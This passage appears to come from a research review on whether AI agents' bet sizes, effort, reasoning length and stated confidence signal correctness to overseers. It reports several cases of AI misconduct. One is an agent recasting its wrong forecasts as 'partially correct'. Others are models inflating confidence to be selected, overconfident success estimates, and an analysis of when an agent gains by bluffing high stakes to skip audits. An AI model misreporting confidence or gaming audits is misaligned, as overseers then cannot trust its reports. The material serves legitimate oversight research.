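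Ding and colleagues don't report whether each agent's larger bets won more often than its smaller ones. But they published every stake, probability, price and result, and kept the same $100 limit throughout, which is nearly everything needed to test whether a stake adds information to a stated probability. The result would be imprecise, because an AUROC based on Grok's 104 bets would be uncertain by about 0.11 in either direction.

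The study also gives overseers a reason to keep their own records. After each match, the agents learned the score and reviewed their forecasts. ChatGPT called its wrong picks "incorrect" only 36% of the time and called most of the rest "partially correct".

### Staking code that never ran

The World Cup agents started every match with the same budget, while the agents in KellyBench had to manage one bankroll through the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Grady and colleagues gave the KellyBench agents past results, player statistics, odds, and a computer for building forecasting programs. Five models each played the season five times.

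Every model lost money on average, with losses ranging from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5. Three of the 25 runs made a profit and six lost the entire bankroll.

Nearly every model discussed the Kelly rule in its reasoning, but many didn't follow it when they bet. In nine runs the agent used no principled method of sizing bets, and in seven it had written Kelly code that it never ran. Kimi wrote a correct function for betting a quarter of the Kelly amount, but couldn't format the commands needed to use it. That run ended with an accidental bet on Burnley against Luton of about £114,000, on a scale where the bankroll started at £100,000. The bet was 98% of the money Kimi had left, so an overseer who treated bet size as a measure of confidence would have mistaken it for one of the most confident bets of the season.

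Even when an agent bet as its forecasting program recommended, the bet could differ from what the agent thought. Grady and colleagues told the agents to follow fixed rules and ignore intuition, because the models might remember how the matches had ended. GPT-5.4 noted in its reasoning that Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, then followed its program's recommendation. Claude Opus 4.6 thought the edge its program found in a Burnley match was implausible, but trusted the program anyway. In both cases, an overseer would have learned more from the agent's reasoning than from its bet.

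Some small stakes were more meaningful. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded from its results that it couldn't beat the bookmakers and cut its bets to pennies for the rest of the season. The rules required at least one bet on every matchday, so this was as close as it could get to not betting. The tiny bets were an accurate sign that it had no edge, but they didn't show which of its predictions were wrong.

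The agents lost money mainly because their forecasts were less accurate than the odds, and poor bet sizing made the losses worse. The bookmakers also took a cut of about 5%, which is hard for anyone to overcome. An experienced human modeller with a week to prepare made 5.1% on 39 bets, but the modeller's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money. All 25 runs covered the same matches, so they are weaker evidence than 25 separate seasons would be.

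Newer models have replaced all five, and at least some forecast better. In simulations by Gu and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were slightly more accurate than the prices on prediction markets. But those simulations used fixed formulas to set the stakes, so they don't show whether newer agents size their own bets more sensibly.

### Adding to a bet with real money

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. The models searched the web, kept notes and traded without human approval. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% to 30.8%.

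An agent that grew more confident in a position it already held could show this by buying more. Some models won more than 80% of the positions they had added to, and others won less than 40%. Adding to a bet might therefore suggest that one agent is right but that another is wrong, though we would need to know the prices to be sure. A contract that costs 80 cents should win about 80% of the time, so a model that adds to positions after their prices have risen will win often even if it has no skill. Zhang and colleagues also don't say how many positions each model added to.

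Grok 4.1 Fast made relatively few, large bets and won only 15% of those it held until the result. Grok 4.20 was the most accurate, winning 52%, but it also had the largest single loss, $928. That loss came outside the weather markets, where most of the trading took place and the model did best. Zhang and colleagues limited each position to 15% of the account, so the largest bets can't be used to compare levels of confidence.

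### Leverage set by the user

People who use a trading agent usually want some control over how much it risks, so its stakes may reflect their preferences. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two cryptocurrency platforms run by their own laboratory, DX Research Group. On the newer platform, users create agents that trade perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of an asset such as bitcoin. Most accounts held $10,000 in simulated money and traded at live prices.

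These agents choose how much leverage to use. With leverage of 5, an agent puts up $1,000 to control a $5,000 position, and a price move of 20% against it would wipe out the $1,000. The exchange liquidates (forcibly closes) the position shortly before that happens.

Users set their agent's risk tolerance on a slider from 1 to 5. Each step raised leverage by an average of 0.425, so moving from 1 to 5 added about 1.7. When users named a leverage in their written instructions, agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Lasting differences between agents, which include their settings and instructions, accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage.

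Leverage did not depend on how risky a trade was. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the asset's price had moved in the previous 24 hours. Prices in the most volatile group had moved 5.7 times as much as in the calmest, but the median leverage was 5 in every group. The share of positions that ended in liquidation rose from 0.7% in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile. An observer could therefore infer something about a user's settings from the leverage, but not how safe the agent considered the trade.

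The platform's designers tried to make agents more careful by having them calculate, before each trade, how far the price could move before the position was liquidated. Agents stated this distance before 45% of their trades. Of those trades, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the rest. Barton and colleagues think that agents that state the distance are trading more aggressively. But they found that agents took positions of the same size whether or not they stated the distance, so the extra liquidations must have another cause.

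Users' settings may be that cause. Agents that bought whatever had been rising, and whose users had set them to trade as often as possible, held about 11% of the positions but had 62% of the liquidations. If these agents always stated the distance, and stating it had no effect of its own, the liquidation rates would be about 5.5% with the statement and 1.4% without it, close to the observed rates. In that case, a statement that looked like caution would be a sign of the riskiest settings. Assigning sliders and instructions to agents at random could separate the effect of the settings from that of the model's judgment.

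Other details of the platform influenced what the agents traded. Agents saw a list of the three assets that had risen most, and were 1.75 times as likely to pick the third asset as the fourth, which was not listed. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under instructions that its user had deleted, and was still citing them three weeks later. An overseer who saw only that agent's trades might think it had a firm view of its own.

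Barton and colleagues also replayed 416 recorded situations with three models, including Claude Fable 5, and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. In part of this test, the models had to make a trade and faced each situation three times. Claude Fable 5 changed the asset or the direction of the trade in 35% of situations, and two versions of Qwen 3.7 did so in 90% to 95%. A large stake is weak evidence of conviction when the agent would probably have made a different trade on another run. Claude's choices were more consistent but no better, since all three models chose about as well as chance.

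These results may not apply to other models, because 86 of the 91 agents active in July 2026 ran on the same version of Qwen. The simulated exchange also liquidated positions later than a real one would have. The laboratory was studying its own product and so has an interest in the findings, but they were unfavorable. The agents lost money overall and did worse than a comparison group of human traders.

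### Stakes computed by a formula

Developers can avoid erratic stakes by having ordinary code set the amount. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Raven-Agent, which trades on Polymarket. A language model estimates the probability that a contract will pay out, and a program stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount, subject to limits.

In March 2026, a contract that would pay if crude oil stayed below $100 until the end of the month cost 0.346. The model estimated a 0.82 probability that it would pay. The Kelly fraction was (0.82 − 0.346) ÷ (1 − 0.346), or 72.5%. The program proposed staking a quarter of that, 18.1%, or $1,812 of a $10,000 bankroll. The program computes the stake from the price and the model's estimate, so an overseer who knows both learns nothing more from the stake about whether the contract will pay.

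Wang and colleagues applied five trading rules to the same archive of forecasts and prices.

| Trading rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every contract that looks underpriced | 58 | −10.7% |
| The same contracts, with stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 on contracts with an edge above five points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 on contracts that pass Raven-Agent's checks | 42 | −4.7% |
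| The contracts that pass, with Raven-Agent's own stakes | 42 | +15.9% |

The forecasts were identical in every row, so forecast quality can't explain the differences in return. The second rule put the most money on the agent's largest disagreements with the market, which were its most expensive mistakes, so an overseer who trusted the largest stakes most would have been badly misled.

Raven-Agent's own stakes also increase with the edge, but they turned a small loss into a gain. There were too few trades, some of them on related events, to show which pattern is typical, and the designers were testing their own system. The system rejects contracts when the market data is out of date or the model rates its own confidence as low, so an overseer who doesn't know these things can learn something from the fact that the agent traded, even if the amount staked adds no information.

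A much larger set of forecasts suggests that a large gap between a model's forecast and the market price isn't a sign that the model is right. Gu and colleagues collected 94,453 forecasts from 18 models on Kalshi and Polymarket events and simulated trades using several fixed formulas, one of which bets in proportion to this gap. As the gap grew, the side the model chose won about as often in one group of models and less often in the others. Larger bets under this formula were therefore no more likely to be on the right side, and often less likely. They could still be more profitable, because a large gap often means that the contract is cheap.

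Other formulas hide the agent's confidence almost completely. *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026) describes a share-trading system whose code bases 95% of a position's weight on the share's rank in a list and 5% on its score, so two shares with nearly the same score can receive quite different amounts of money. The code then limits each position to 25% of the portfolio.

Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) had language models classify financial news and measured the models' confidence from their token probabilities. A portfolio built from only the high-confidence predictions had a return, relative to its volatility, about 20% higher than one built from all the predictions. Low-confidence predictions earned nothing extra, and sorting by the models' stated confidence brought no comparable gain. This is a good reason to use token probabilities when deciding how much to stake. But the study doesn't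 show whether the stakes an agent chooses reveal its accuracy, because the researchers decided how to invest the money.

*Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (2026) reports a more favourable result for agents, which had to split a large order for shares into smaller trades over a period, such as 50 minutes, at the best possible prices. When the models stated higher confidence, they concentrated more of the order in a few time slots. They also got better results when they were more confident, even after allowing for the size of the order and the volatility of the share. Since stated confidence was already a good predictor of success, the overseer may not need to look at how the agent divided the order.

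### Profit without accuracy

The earlier example of a forecaster who made money despite being less accurate than the market is one case of a general result from Gu and colleagues. An agent with forecast p faces a price q and buys 2(p − q) contracts, where a negative number means selling. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Before fees, the agent's profit is

2(p − q)(y − q) = [(q − y)² − (p − y)²] + (p − q)²

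The term in square brackets is the price's squared error minus the forecast's, so it is positive when the agent was more accurate than the market. The last term depends only on how far the agent disagreed with the market, and is never negative. In the earlier example, with a forecast of 0.9, a price of 0.5 and a true chance of 0.6, the accuracy term averages −0.08 and the disagreement term is 0.16, so the average profit is 0.08.

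With real forecasts, GPT-5.5 made a simulated profit of 16.8% under one prompt even though it was less accurate than the market. Its lower accuracy reduced its return by 15.4 percentage points, but its disagreement with the market added 32.2. Raven-Agent's 42 selected trades also made money, although their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than it would have got by always forecasting 50%.

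The formula an agent uses to size its bets can affect its profit more than its forecasts do. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat the market's accuracy by similar small margins, and they made simulated profits of 29.0% and 26.7% when their stakes were proportional to the gap between their forecast and the market price. Under the Kelly rule, the differences that Gu and colleagues publish imply that Claude Fable 5 lost everything, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 1,250%. This difference in returns does not show that one model was right and the other wrong.

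An agent can also be right about an event and lose money on it, or the reverse. In the Polymarket part of Prediction Arena, Grok 4.20 won 71% of its settled positions but lost 1.9% of its money. It made only 18 trades, so the 71% must be either five wins out of seven or ten out of 14. GLM-4.7 won 10.5% of its settled positions but lost only 0.1% of its money. On the DX platform, 43% of positions moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within a day, but the agents held nearly half of these too long and closed them at a loss.

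Gu and colleagues also tried one formula with real money. Over 26 days of trading on Kalshi, using forecasts from Gemini 3, the formula turned $200 into $361, a return of 80%, although only 51% of the trades won. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%.

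## Time and computing effort as a stake

It makes sense for an agent to bet more when it expects to be right, but the reason to work longer is often that the problem is hard. More effort can therefore go with a lower chance of being right. Rats wait longer for a reward when they are more likely to have chosen correctly, but they do this waiting after the choice, when it can't change the result. An AI agent spends most of its effort earlier, on finding the answer.

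A sensible agent would put the most effort into problems of middling difficulty. If it is already 99% sure of its answer, more checking can raise its chance of being right by at most one percentage point, and if it has almost no hope of solving the problem, more work is unlikely to help either. A quick answer can therefore mean that the agent found the problem easy or that it gave up.

### Effort across tasks and within one task

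Suppose an agent attempts an easy task 200 times and a hard task 200 times, and the time it takes varies from attempt to attempt.

| Task | Time taken | Attempts | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 minutes | 100 | 90 |
| Easy | 20 minutes | 100 | 95 |
| Hard | 50 minutes | 100 | 30 |
| Hard | 100 minutes | 100 | 40 |

Within each task, the longer attempts were right more often, and speed as a sign of a right answer has an AUROC of only 0.41 for the easy task and 0.45 for the hard one. Pooling all 400 attempts reverses the pattern, so that speed looks like a good sign of a right answer, with an AUROC of 0.79. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

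An overseer deciding which tasks to check should start with the ones that took longest, but when choosing between two attempts at the same task should prefer the longer one, at least in this example. With real agents, the longer attempt at a task could also be less likely to be right, because an agent that has taken a wrong approach may keep working.

### The length of a reasoning trace

A trace is a reasoning model's written reasoning. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a short trace predicted a right answer. It tested four mid-sized models, all built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on ten question sets covering subjects such as medicine, science and trivia. Each model also stated its confidence, in one of three formats. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the models and question sets.

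| How the model stated its confidence | Stated confidence | Short trace | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten verbal classes | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| A number from 0 to 100 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Five guesses, each with a number | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Trace length and stated confidence were about equally good signals. Devic and colleagues put both on the same scale and added them, and the sum beat either signal alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, question set and format. The betting experiments left open whether a model's behaviour adds information to its stated confidence. In this study it does, although spending more effort is a sign of error. This may be partly because stated confidence is coarse. One of the models only ever gave multiples of 5, most often 85 or 95, and trace length can separate answers that share a number.

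Some of the predictive power could be an artefact of the models' 4,096-token limit, because any trace that hit the limit before reaching an answer would have been very long and wrong.

Problem difficulty explains some of the link between trace length and errors, but apparently not all of it. Devic and colleagues gave one model 10,000 maths problems that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty. Trace length still predicted errors among problems of similar difficulty. But a problem that GPT-4o rates as easy may be hard for another model, so difficulty could still explain the remaining link.

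Devic and colleagues concluded that length becomes a useful signal only after a model has been trained to reason, because in the original Qwen2.5 model its AUROC was about 0.60. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes this. On a set of 500 maths problems with open answers, length had an average AUROC of 0.87 for four models that reasoned first and 0.88 for four that didn't. (Two Qwen3 models counted in both groups, with their reasoning mode switched on and off.)

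Althoubi attributes the difference to question format. Across all models, the AUROC of output length ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended maths and from 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions, where length varies less. This explanation fits both sets of results, since many of the questions Devic and colleagues used were multiple choice.

The two studies also differ over words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". Devic and colleagues found that counting a few of these words predicted errors about as well as length did, and suggested that they are one reason why length predicts errors. In one of Althoubi's tests, the count had an AUROC of 0.81, which fell to 0.47 once Althoubi removed the part that length could predict, so a high count may just reflect a long trace.

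Length also predicts correctness less reliably on some kinds of work than on others. Its AUROC fell by between 0.08 and 0.22 when Althoubi moved from the 500 maths problems to four other tests. Two of those tests were multiple choice, which probably explains part of the fall. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), longer traces even went with slightly better results. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.50 for its shortest quarter of traces to 0.58 for its longest, perhaps because finding every causal link in a text takes thoroughness.

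The length of a single trace is weak evidence of whether its answer is right, even where the average difference is large. In *U-Space* (2026), the median trace behind a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median trace behind a right one, depending on the test, but the two groups' lengths overlapped heavily.

An overseer with more computing available could ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary. Using eight answers per question, Althoubi got average AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.88 with this method. But reasoning makes a model's mistakes more alike. When Qwen3 8B got a maths problem wrong more than once, two of its wrong answers matched 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% with it on. The matching rate rose in all ten such comparisons, so an overseer will sometimes see strong agreement on a wrong answer.

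### What agents spend on a task

Agents use far more tokens than models that answer a single question, because they read files, run programs and feed the results back into the model. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models each attempt 500 real software problems four times. As in the worked example, agents had the lowest success rate on the problems where they used the most tokens.

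When Bai and colleagues ranked the four attempts at each problem by cost, the pattern matched the example only between the two cheapest. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest to the second cheapest, then levelled off. The most expensive attempts contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file. An overseer with several attempts at one problem might therefore be wary of the cheapest, but has no reason to give extra weight to the most expensive.

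A token count means little unless we know which agent it came from. On the same problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. All the models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved, but the difference was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi K2. Token use that was high for the model was therefore a clearer warning sign with Kimi K2 than with GPT-5. The software around the model also matters. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost of building the same feature with the same model varied about 2.5-fold depending on that software.

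An overseer might ask an agent to commit in advance, for example by stating how many tokens it expects to need. Bai and colleagues tried this and found correlations of at most 0.39 between predicted and actual use, and the models consistently underestimated their use. A small budget request is therefore poor evidence that a task will be easy.

### Persisting in a failing course

People sometimes put more money into a failing project because they have already invested in it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. If agents do the same, a growing investment could signal earlier mistakes. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini with a classic business exercise. The model played an executive who gave $10 million to one of two company divisions, learned how that division had done over five years, and then split another $20 million between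 the two.

The model behaved sensibly. It gave the division it had chosen an average of $14.41 million after good results and $4.65 million after bad ones. After bad results, it gave slightly more, $5.18 million, to a division that a predecessor had chosen. If the model had been escalating its commitment, it would have given more to the division it had chosen itself.

In other versions of the experiment, two copies of the model discussed the second investment after bad results. They escalated in 46.2% of cases when one copy had the final say, and in 99.2% when they decided as equals. But the published figures contradict one another. The average share given to one division is listed as 46% for the first group, 99% for the second and 49% for both together, which is impossible because the groups were almost the same size. The experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

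In the last version, the prompt described an executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years, held stock options tied to it, and faced a divorce and a child's college fees. The model gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues treat this as escalation, but the prompt gave the character a financial reason to favour the division. The answers also varied little across the 2,000 trials, and the published quartiles imply that at least half were either exactly 64.61% or exactly 83.60%. The size of the investment mostly reflected the role the experimenters wrote.

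Agents can also persist because they fail to stop when they should, even without any attachment to past effort. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. The researchers asked the agents whether each result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question couldn't affect the work. Where they recorded these judgments, the agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet even after five useless results in a row, five of the seven rarely stopped searching to give an answer, doing so on at most 7% of questions.

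Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own, but when the researchers made it answer there, it got 114 right. Three smaller models, told how many actions they had, tended to wait until their last action to answer. When Zhang and colleagues raised the limit from 8 to 16 actions, these models made about twice as many calls to the failing tool and were right no more often. The amount of searching depended on the limit, so an overseer could have learned little from it about whether the answer was right.

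Coding agents persist in a similar way. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took software problems that agents could normally solve and added obstacles that only outside help could remove, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change. In 98.6% of these runs, the agent found enough evidence to know it was stuck, usually within about the first ten of its 80 steps. In 33.5%, it still used up its whole budget.

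Using up the budget was therefore a strong warning that a run faced a lasting obstacle, because only 1.5% of runs without one reached the limit. If one task in ten had such an obstacle, about 70% of the runs that reached the limit would be blocked. But the warning depends on the tools available. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for asking a human for help, the share of blocked runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%.

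### How well agents predict their own success

An overseer could ask the agent how likely it is to succeed instead of interpreting its effort, but the answers are poor on long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work, at three points during it, and afterwards. Before the work, the copy could read the code but not run it. Afterwards, it could inspect the proposed change. In another version of the final check, the copy was prompted to look for bugs first.

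| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC three-quarters through | AUROC afterwards | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident after the work, and their estimates hardly separated successes from failures. Estimates made beforehand ranked the tasks slightly better for all three, even though the copy making them had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible solution raises the model's confidence, while without one it has to reason about what makes the task difficult. With only 100 tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance. Claude's 0.64 could reflect a true value anywhere from 0.49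 to 0.78.

Claude's doubts during the work were no more useful for predicting failure. Its average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell slightly further on the tasks that Claude went on to solve. An overseer who stopped the runs in which confidence dropped most would have stopped a somewhat larger share of the successful runs than of the failed ones.

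Looking for bugs improved calibration by lowering the estimates, but GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates fell equally for right and wrong solutions. Rescaling the original estimates to fit the results reduced the calibration error much further, to 0.01. This is a small achievement, because always stating the average success rate would do the same.

Training can improve the predictions. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model on simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping. At every step the agent stated its chance of eventually succeeding, and the training rewarded it by using the quadratic scoring rule to compare that stated chance with the outcome of the whole attempt. The table compares the AUROC of the agent's predictions with that of a simple program that used only the step number and how much the agent had written.

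| Tasks | Stated confidence before training | Stated confidence after training | Step number and length only | Trained confidence after removing step and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Text games | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Shopping | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

For two of the three kinds of task, the effort spent so far predicted success better than the trained agent did, probably because an attempt ends when it succeeds, so most late steps come from failed attempts. But effort provides no information at the first step, and by the time it does, there is little work left to save. The last column shows that the agent's confidence after training also added information that effort did not provide, whereas it had added very little before training.

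The choice of scoring rule seemed to matter less than the theory suggests. In the shopping tasks, six kinds of reward gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88. One of them makes exaggerating a better strategy than reporting honestly, but it still produced a good ranking.

Hathidara also trained an agent while it worked on the household tasks, giving it several attempts at each. The agent learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it remained much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent could help an overseer decide which tasks to give to someone else, but not which of its attempts to accept.

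Another approach has a second model examine the record of the agent's work. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) breaks the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller ones, such as "the reported bug is gone" and "no new bugs have appeared". The second model uses evidence from the record to estimate the probability that each smaller claim is true, and the method multiplies these probabilities. On software, office and other skilled tasks, this gave better-calibrated estimates than asking a model directly. Each estimate cost 4 to 7 cents.

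Some of the improvement may come from multiplying the estimates. Five claims at 90% each give an overall estimate of 59%, so the method corrects overconfidence even if the individual estimates are no better than before. It can also overcorrect, because if the claims tend to be true or false together, the real chance that all five are true could be as high as 90%. Either way, the overseer gets a list of claims and can check the doubtful ones without redoing the whole task.

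## When the agent knows its stake is being read

None of the studies so far used an agent's stake to decide whether to accept its work. An overseer who trusts large stakes will want to do that, for instance by skipping checks on answers the agent has bet heavily on. An agent that benefits from having its work accepted then has a reason to bet heavily on answers it doubts.

The economist Michael Spence worked out in 1973 when a signal can stay informative even though the sender knows it is being read. In his model, job applicants know how productive they are and employers don't. A degree can tell employers who the productive applicants are, even if the course taught them nothing useful, as long as it takes productive people less effort to get than it takes others. If it took everyone the same effort, unproductive applicants would have as much reason to get one. For an AI agent, the equivalent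 condition is that it should expect to lose more from a high stake when its answer is likely to be wrong. A bet that the agent loses only when it is wrong seems to meet this condition, but a lot depends on the amounts and on how often anyone finds the mistakes.

### When bluffing pays

Suppose an overseer accepts every answer with a high stake and discards the rest. The agent gains 10 points for each accepted answer and nothing for a discarded one. The overseer audits a random tenth of the accepted answers, and when an audit finds a mistake, the agent loses the 10 points and a further 5. An answer with a 20% chance of being right has an 8% chance of being found wrong in an audit. Staking high on it therefore earns the agent 10 − 0.08 × 15 = 8.8 points on average, while staking low earns nothing, so the agent does better by staking high even though the answer is probably wrong.

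If the overseer audits a share a of high-stake answers, the penalty is L and the chance of being right is p, a high stake earns on average

10 − a(1 − p)(10 + L)

Auditing every answer wouldn't solve the problem, because with a penalty of 5 the agent would still do better by betting high on any answer with more than a one-in-three chance of being right. The table shows how large the penalty has to be before the agent no longer gains from bluffing.

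| Share of high-stake answers audited | Answer certain to be wrong | Answer 50% likely to be right | Answer 90% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 50% | 10 | 30 | 190 |
| 10% | 90 | 190 | 990 |
| 1% | 990 | 1,990 | 9,990 |

If an overseer wants high stakes only on answers at least 90% likely to be right, and audits one in ten, the penalty must therefore be 990 points, almost 100 times the value of acceptance. This works only if the agent has 990 points to lose, and a nearly bankrupt agent can lose only the few points it has left, however large the penalty.

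The result changes if the overseer checks the low-stake answers, instead of discarding them, and accepts the right ones. A high stake is still more expensive for an agent that is probably wrong, but such an agent also gains more by avoiding the check. Its average gain from betting high rather than low is

(1 − p)(10 − a(10 + L))

An agent's chance of being right affects the size of this gain but not whether it is positive. With a penalty of 5, every agent with any doubt bets high if the audit rate is below two-thirds, and none does if the rate is above that. Either way, the overseer can't tell good answers from bad ones by their stakes.

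One fix is to give high stakes a small benefit that doesn't depend on being right, such as usually avoiding a check. Suppose the delay from a check loses the agent 1 point. If the overseer audits one high-stake answer in ten and the penalty for a wrong answer it finds is 190 points, the agent does best to bet high only when it is more than 90% sure.

An agent can end up bluffing without having worked out that bluffing helps it. A developer who keeps whichever version of an agent gets the most work accepted will tend to keep the one that bluffs. An overseer therefore can't rely on a record from before stakes affected whether work was accepted. In Todasco's pilot, for example, the largest bets were right 99% of the time, but betting more didn't let an agent avoid a check.

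### Confidence that decides who gets the work

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether language models exaggerate their confidence when they are rewarded for reporting it as high. The study used stated confidence, but agents have the same incentive to exaggerate when they commit stakes. Six agents proposed sources for each of 200 web searches, and a platform used the proposals of the two most confident agents. The researchers kept the proposals and the agents' original confidence fixed, then asked the agents to report their confidence again under different payment rules.

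Agents reported confidence 22 percentage points higher on average when they were rewarded for being selected than when the researchers only repeated the question. Of the agents whose original confidence had been too low for selection, 96% now reported enough to pass the cutoff. A penalty based on the Brier score reduced the average increase to 7 points, but 52% of this group still passed.

The proof that proper scoring rules reward honesty assumes that the agent gets only the score, but here it also gets a prize for being selected. Under the quadratic rule, exaggerating by d lowers the expected score by d², so an agent that believes 0.60 and reports 0.70 loses only 0.01 on average. If the higher report takes it past the cutoff, any prize above 0.01 makes the exaggeration worthwhile. Giving the score more weight narrows the range of beliefs for which exaggerating is worthwhile, but an agent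 close enough to the cutoff will always gain by it.

Zhou and colleagues propose a payment rule with four parts:

- The platform subtracts whatever selection was worth to the agent.
- It charges the agent for the value the others lose because the agent took a place.
- It pays the agent if an audit finds that its selected work was good.
- It scores the agent's confidence with the quadratic rule.

The platform audits work at random, including work it didn't select. If it audits a tenth of the work, it multiplies the payments that depend on audits by ten, so that average payments are the same as if it had audited everything.

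An honest report is the agent's single best choice under this rule, but the proof assumes that agents finish their work before they report, care only about their average payoff in the current round, and don't collude. It also assumes that the audit rate doesn't depend on their reports and that the platform knows exactly what selection is worth to each agent. This last condition is probably the hardest to meet outside a test. In simulations where the platform's estimate of this value was off by 5%, it chose the same agents in the same order as with honest reports only 46.5% of the time.

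Another experiment gave the models a tool that showed the average payoff of every possible report. With the tool, 75% passed the cutoff under the Brier penalty alone, up from 52% without it, but only 0.8% did under the four-part rule. A simpler rule that only subtracts the value of selection and scores the confidence did nearly as well, at 2.1%. Agents that can calculate their payoffs better therefore seem more likely to give whichever report the rule rewards, whether or not it is honest.

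Rare audits also make payments erratic. With an audit rate of 10%, the platform audited none of the six agents in about half the rounds, and the variance of the payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with full auditing. A risk-averse agent, or one that could run out of money, may not behave as the proof assumes.

Honest reports helped the platform choose better sources. In simulations, the quality of the selected sources was 0.33 with only the Brier penalty and 0.45 under the four-part rule, on a scale where 1 is best. But honesty can't correct the agents' own misjudgments. Their original confidence had a Brier score of 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. When the agents adjusted their confidence with a separate calibration method, the Brier score improved to 0.198, but the quality of the sources that this confidence would select fell from 0.45 to 0.36.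 The platform needs confidence that ranks the six agents well, which better calibration doesn't guarantee.

### Wagers that measure an advantage

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, use actual wagers. In their system, WALLA, each model makes a forecast and bets on it, and the platform averages the forecasts, giving more weight to those with larger bets. In an older mechanism of this kind, a bettor who cares only about average winnings should bet either nothing or the maximum. WALLA gets graded bets by adding a charge that grows with the square of the wager. If w is the wager, s the agent's score, b a baseline score computed from the other agents' forecasts, and c a constant, the agent receives

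w(s − b) − cw²

An agent that expects to beat the baseline by A will receive Aw − cw² on average from a bet of w. This is highest when w = A/(2c), and an agent that doesn't expect to beat the baseline should bet nothing.

The wager therefore measures how much better the agent expects to do than the others, which can differ greatly from how likely it is to be right. Suppose the platform uses squared error, the baseline is the others' combined forecast, and the agent knows that forecast but trusts its own. Its expected advantage is then the square of the difference between the two probabilities. If the agent is 90% sure and the others say 50%, the advantage is 0.16. If the others say 88%, the advantage is 0.0004 and the agent should bet almost nothing, although it is still 90% sure. Kelly bettors also stake little when the price already reflects their view. This is fine for combining forecasts,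 but an overseer who treated small wagers as a sign of doubt would waste time checking answers on which everyone agreed.

Luo and colleagues prove that an honest forecast is best whatever the other agents do. The proof requires a proper scoring rule, an agent that maximizes its average payout on each question, and a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own forecast or wager. The platform must learn the outcome of every question it settles. It may also have to pay out more than it takes in, though the loss on each question has a fixed limit. The proof doesn't require the agent's beliefs to be accurate, so an overconfident model may bet too much even when it reports its beliefs honestly.

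One version of WALLA also lets an agent profit without knowing anything about the outcome. Its baseline is the average of the other agents' scores. Suppose two agents bet the same amount, and one forecasts 20% and the other 80%. Whatever happens, one has a squared error of 0.04 and the other 0.64, an average of 0.34. A third agent that forecasts 50% has a squared error of 0.25, so it beats the baseline by 0.09, and a small bet is sure to win. The other version combines the forecasts before scoring them, which prevents this.

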